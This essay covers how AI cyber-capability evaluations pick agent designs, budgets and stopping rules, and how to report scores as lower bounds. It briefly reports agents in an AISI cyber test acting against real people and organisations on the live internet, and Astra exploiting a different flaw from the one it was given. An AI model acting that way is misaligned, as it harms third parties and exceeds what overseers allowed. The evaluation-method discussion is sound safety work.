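Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular does not describe the scaffold, the number of agents or the token limit, and OpenAI's summary of the same tests adds only that they ran in sandboxes without public internet access. The omission matters most for the seven hardest challenges, which neither model solved, because Astra may be unable to solve them with any design or only with the one Irregular used.

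Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration, or teamwork among agents, as one of the general abilities the company tested. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's cyber tests included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also used. The two companies' scores would be comparable only if they used similar scaffolds, budgets and numbers of attempts.

AISI has published more than most evaluators about budgets. In the tests for its post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. The post recommends that evaluators publish their limits so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. It compares different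 agent budgets but not different team designs.

| Tests | Agents | Budget or attempts stated | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, expert-led tests of Astra | Up to 64 sub-agents | 29 hours plus 12 for the browser; within 12 for the operating system | Tokens, cost, number of runs, how one agent would have done |
| OpenAI, benchmark tests of Astra | Not stated | Five attempts on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench; a token limit on ExploitGym | Whether sub-agents were available |
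| Irregular, tests of Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Scaffold, token limit, attempts per challenge |
| AISI and Irregular, study of budgets | Apparently one | 50 million tokens; 1,000 rounds | Whether a team would have done better |

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim reported without its elicitation set-up is a claim about one testing configuration. By that standard, most published scores for Astra are claims about configurations that outsiders could not reproduce.

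### A procedure for choosing designs

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do could start with the simplest design and work up:

1. **A tuned single agent.** *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends improving the agent on a separate set of development tasks until it no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings diminishing returns.
2. **The same agent with repeated independent attempts.** This takes no design work, and the first attempt at each task also supplies the single-agent score.
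3. **A hierarchical team whose planner can retry.** The planner that David and Gervais tested could not.
4. **A team with shared structured memory.** If this one wins, the evaluator should give the single agent the same memory, to check that the extra agents were needed.

An evaluator who wants to imitate likely attackers would replace the last two designs with a commercial coding agent with sub-agents enabled. An evaluator who wants to track progress would choose one design and keep using it.

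All the designs should have the same spending limit on each task, and the right limit also depends on the purpose of the test. AISI and Irregular suggest looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the limit is low, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again as more money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

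Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with a limit of $10, 50% with $20 and 65% with $40, and that every run spends its whole limit. The cost per success is then $50, $40 and about $62, respectively. An attacker trying to minimize cost per success would probably choose the $20 limit. For measuring the most the model can do, $40 is better, and a higher limit may be better still. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether increasing the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

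A larger budget can also bring a single agent's score closer to a team's. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a team using four times as many tokens as a single agent would have to score about 11 points higher just to match what the agent could do with the team's budget.

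That exchange rate won't hold everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers seven benchmarks, found that the value of parallel attempts depended strongly on the kind of task and the budget, so evaluators have to measure the second design on their own tasks.

The evaluator runs all the designs on one set of tasks, then compares the best team with the repeated single agent on a fresh set. If the team's gain meets a threshold, such as five percentage points, that team becomes the new baseline and the evaluator tries another design. If the gain is smaller, the search stops. The threshold should be fixed in advance because a developer that hopes to release a model could otherwise stop as soon as the results look reassuring.

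The threshold should depend on the decision at stake. If a policy requires stronger safeguards for models that solve half the tasks, a five-point gain could trigger that requirement for a model at 48% but not for one at 20%.

Evaluators also need enough tasks for the threshold they use. If two designs get different results on a fifth of the tasks, a comparison on 150 tasks has a margin of error of about seven points. An observed gain of zero would be compatible with a real gain of more than five points, so stopping would be premature. Ruling out a five-point gain would take about 300 tasks. Evaluators can also run out of tasks, because a set they have used to choose between two designs is no longer fresh for the next comparison.

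### How a design can win by chance

Fresh tasks are necessary because the winner of a small test usually owes part of its score to luck. Suppose an evaluator tries five designs once each on 20 tasks, and every design has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11.2 percentage points.

The best of five independent scores is, on average, about 1.16 standard errors, or 13 points, above the true rate. The winning design will therefore score about 63% on average, although it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one of the five scores 60% or higher is about 77%.

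Picking the top-scoring team design inflates its lead over the single agent. If four team designs and a single agent are all equally good, the top-scoring team will lead the single agent by about 11 points on average. That is as large as many of the gains researchers have attributed to teamwork.

In practice the error is usually somewhat smaller, because all the designs attempt the same tasks and a hard set lowers every design's score. If half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, the winner scores about 59% on average. Using more tasks also reduces the error. With 80 tasks and no differences between them, the winner would average between 56% and 57%.

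Running the winner on fresh tasks removes the error, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. In the example, the winner's average score would fall from 63% to 50%. Chance alone would produce this drop, but harder tasks could also cause one. Running the single agent on the same fresh tasks helps to tell the two explanations apart.

Trying more designs makes the error worse. With 20 equally good designs instead of five, the winner would average about 71% on the same 20 tasks. It therefore becomes more important to retest the winner on fresh tasks as evaluators try more designs.

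### Weighing success against cost

David and Gervais propose a rule for choosing a design for each task. For each design, the evaluator predicts the chance of a validated finding, S, and the cost of the run, C. The rule picks the design with the highest value of

U = S − λC,

where λ is the weight the evaluator puts on cost. If a finding is worth V dollars, setting λ = 1/V gives the same choice as picking the design with the highest expected value after costs.

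In the study, running three independent agents instead of one cost about $0.47 for each extra finding. Under the rule, evaluators choose the single agent if an extra finding is worth less than that, and the three independent agents if it is worth more.

An evaluator who applied the rule to the study's averages would never choose the other three designs, because either the single agent or the independent agents always offer better value.

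The best choice can differ between settings, because independent attempts helped more in blackbox tests than in whitebox ones. If the extra attempts cost the same in both, each additional finding cost about $0.31 without the source code and $0.93 with it. A team that audits its own code might therefore prefer the single agent, even if an outside tester would pay for three.

David and Gervais suggest predicting S and C from features of the task, such as the number of places to attack, the number of steps the exploit needs and whether the source code is visible. Early signs from the run, such as failed tool calls, could improve the predictions. They did not build such a predictor because they wanted to keep its errors out of their comparison of designs, so nobody knows how well it would choose. Twenty targets are also very few to train it on. The rule also picks the highest of several estimates,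 so it is subject to the same selection error as any other comparison that picks a winning design.

The weight on cost, λ, depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do would set λ to zero and work within the available budget. An evaluator imitating likely attackers would choose a value based on what those attackers can spend and hope to gain. The rule does not work for tracking progress, because switching designs would make earlier and later results no longer comparable.

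### An endless search

One objection to this procedure is that the possible designs are endless, so testing four or five proves little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators have brought out its best performance. A new scaffold or more training might make the model succeed where it had failed.

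That argument is correct, but it applies equally to single agents. Evaluators have to stop somewhere, and a rule fixed in advance at least shows how thoroughly they searched. The procedure is also more informative when the designs work in different ways. If a planner that can retry doesn't improve results, renaming its specialists is unlikely to help, but giving them shared memory might. If one design's success rate stops rising as its budget grows, that is only partly reassuring, because another design might still do better.

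For a release decision, evaluators can allow for untested designs by leaving a margin below the danger threshold. Nobody has established how wide the margin should be. Published comparisons suggest it should be wider when the best single agent is poorly tuned, because scaffolds have raised scores most when the baseline was weak.

### The cost of more tests

An institute or a large developer should be able to afford the model usage needed to test several designs. With a limit of $30 per task, enough for three single-agent runs at AISI's average of $10, screening the repeated single agent and two teams on 40 tasks would cost at most $3,600. Confirming the better team against the repeated single agent would add $9,000 on 150 fresh tasks, or $18,000 on 300. Writing hundreds of good tasks would probably cost far more, and long cyber ranges such as Zero Energy are too expensive to run in those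 numbers.

Evaluators can save money by stopping a test once its result is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a program that tracks the range in which a model's success rate probably lies, and ends the runs when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks are very different from long attacks, so the reduction in cyber tests may be smaller. The program also requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, because a single success may be what evaluators are looking for.

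Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, describe stopping rules for ranking and selecting models. Evaluators comparing team designs could use such a rule to drop a clearly losing design early and spend more of their money on close comparisons, but they would still need the fresh tasks.

Running more tests also raises the chance of an accident. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of a single challenge. The rate is weak evidence about other tests, but evaluators need strict isolation and monitoring in place before they start running hundreds of attempts with several agents in each.

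### Whether publication helps attackers

A strong team design is useful to attackers as well as evaluators. David and Gervais published their code and prompts, but warned that such releases could be misused and need strict access control. OpenAI ran expert-led tests but withheld the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the exploits, partly because some systems may still be unpatched.

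Evaluators can publish enough detail for readers to interpret a score but not enough for attackers to reproduce it. The number of agents, the broad design, the token limit and the number of attempts are of little use to an attacker by themselves. Prompts, specialist tools and documents are much more useful, and evaluators can share them privately with institutes that want to check the result. OpenAI's statement that Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents, for example, helps readers and reveals little that attackers could use.

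Even general findings could save attackers some effort, for example by showing that shared memory is worth building. But attackers can already buy coding agents that manage sub-agents, and the RAND study suggests that even a plain prompt can be quite effective. The greater danger is probably that officials will mistake a single-agent score for the limit of what a model can do.

### Reporting a score as a lower bound

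AISI writes that if success is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI likewise calls its evaluations of Astra a lower bound, because longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. To use such a number, readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. A useful report would read something like this:

> The best of the four designs tested, a planner with specialists that could retry, solved 60% of 150 fresh tasks (95% interval 52% to 68%). It had one attempt at each task, with a $30 limit that included the planner's tokens. The tuned single agent, with repeated attempts and the same limit, solved 52%. Success was still rising when spending reached the limit.

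The report should also give the model version, the number of contexts used to make decisions, the agents' tools and internet access, and whether the agents had the source code. If evaluators did not test a team, the report should list that as a limit on the evidence. Otherwise, readers could assume that a team would not have helped.

Although an unlucky choice of design makes a score too low, a score reported as a lower bound can still be too high because of a lucky sample of tasks. In the example, the cautious lower bound is therefore 52%, the bottom of the interval, rather than 60%. A lenient check or a leaked solution can also inflate a score. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench may be too high because its training data included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one and used that to take control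 of the program.
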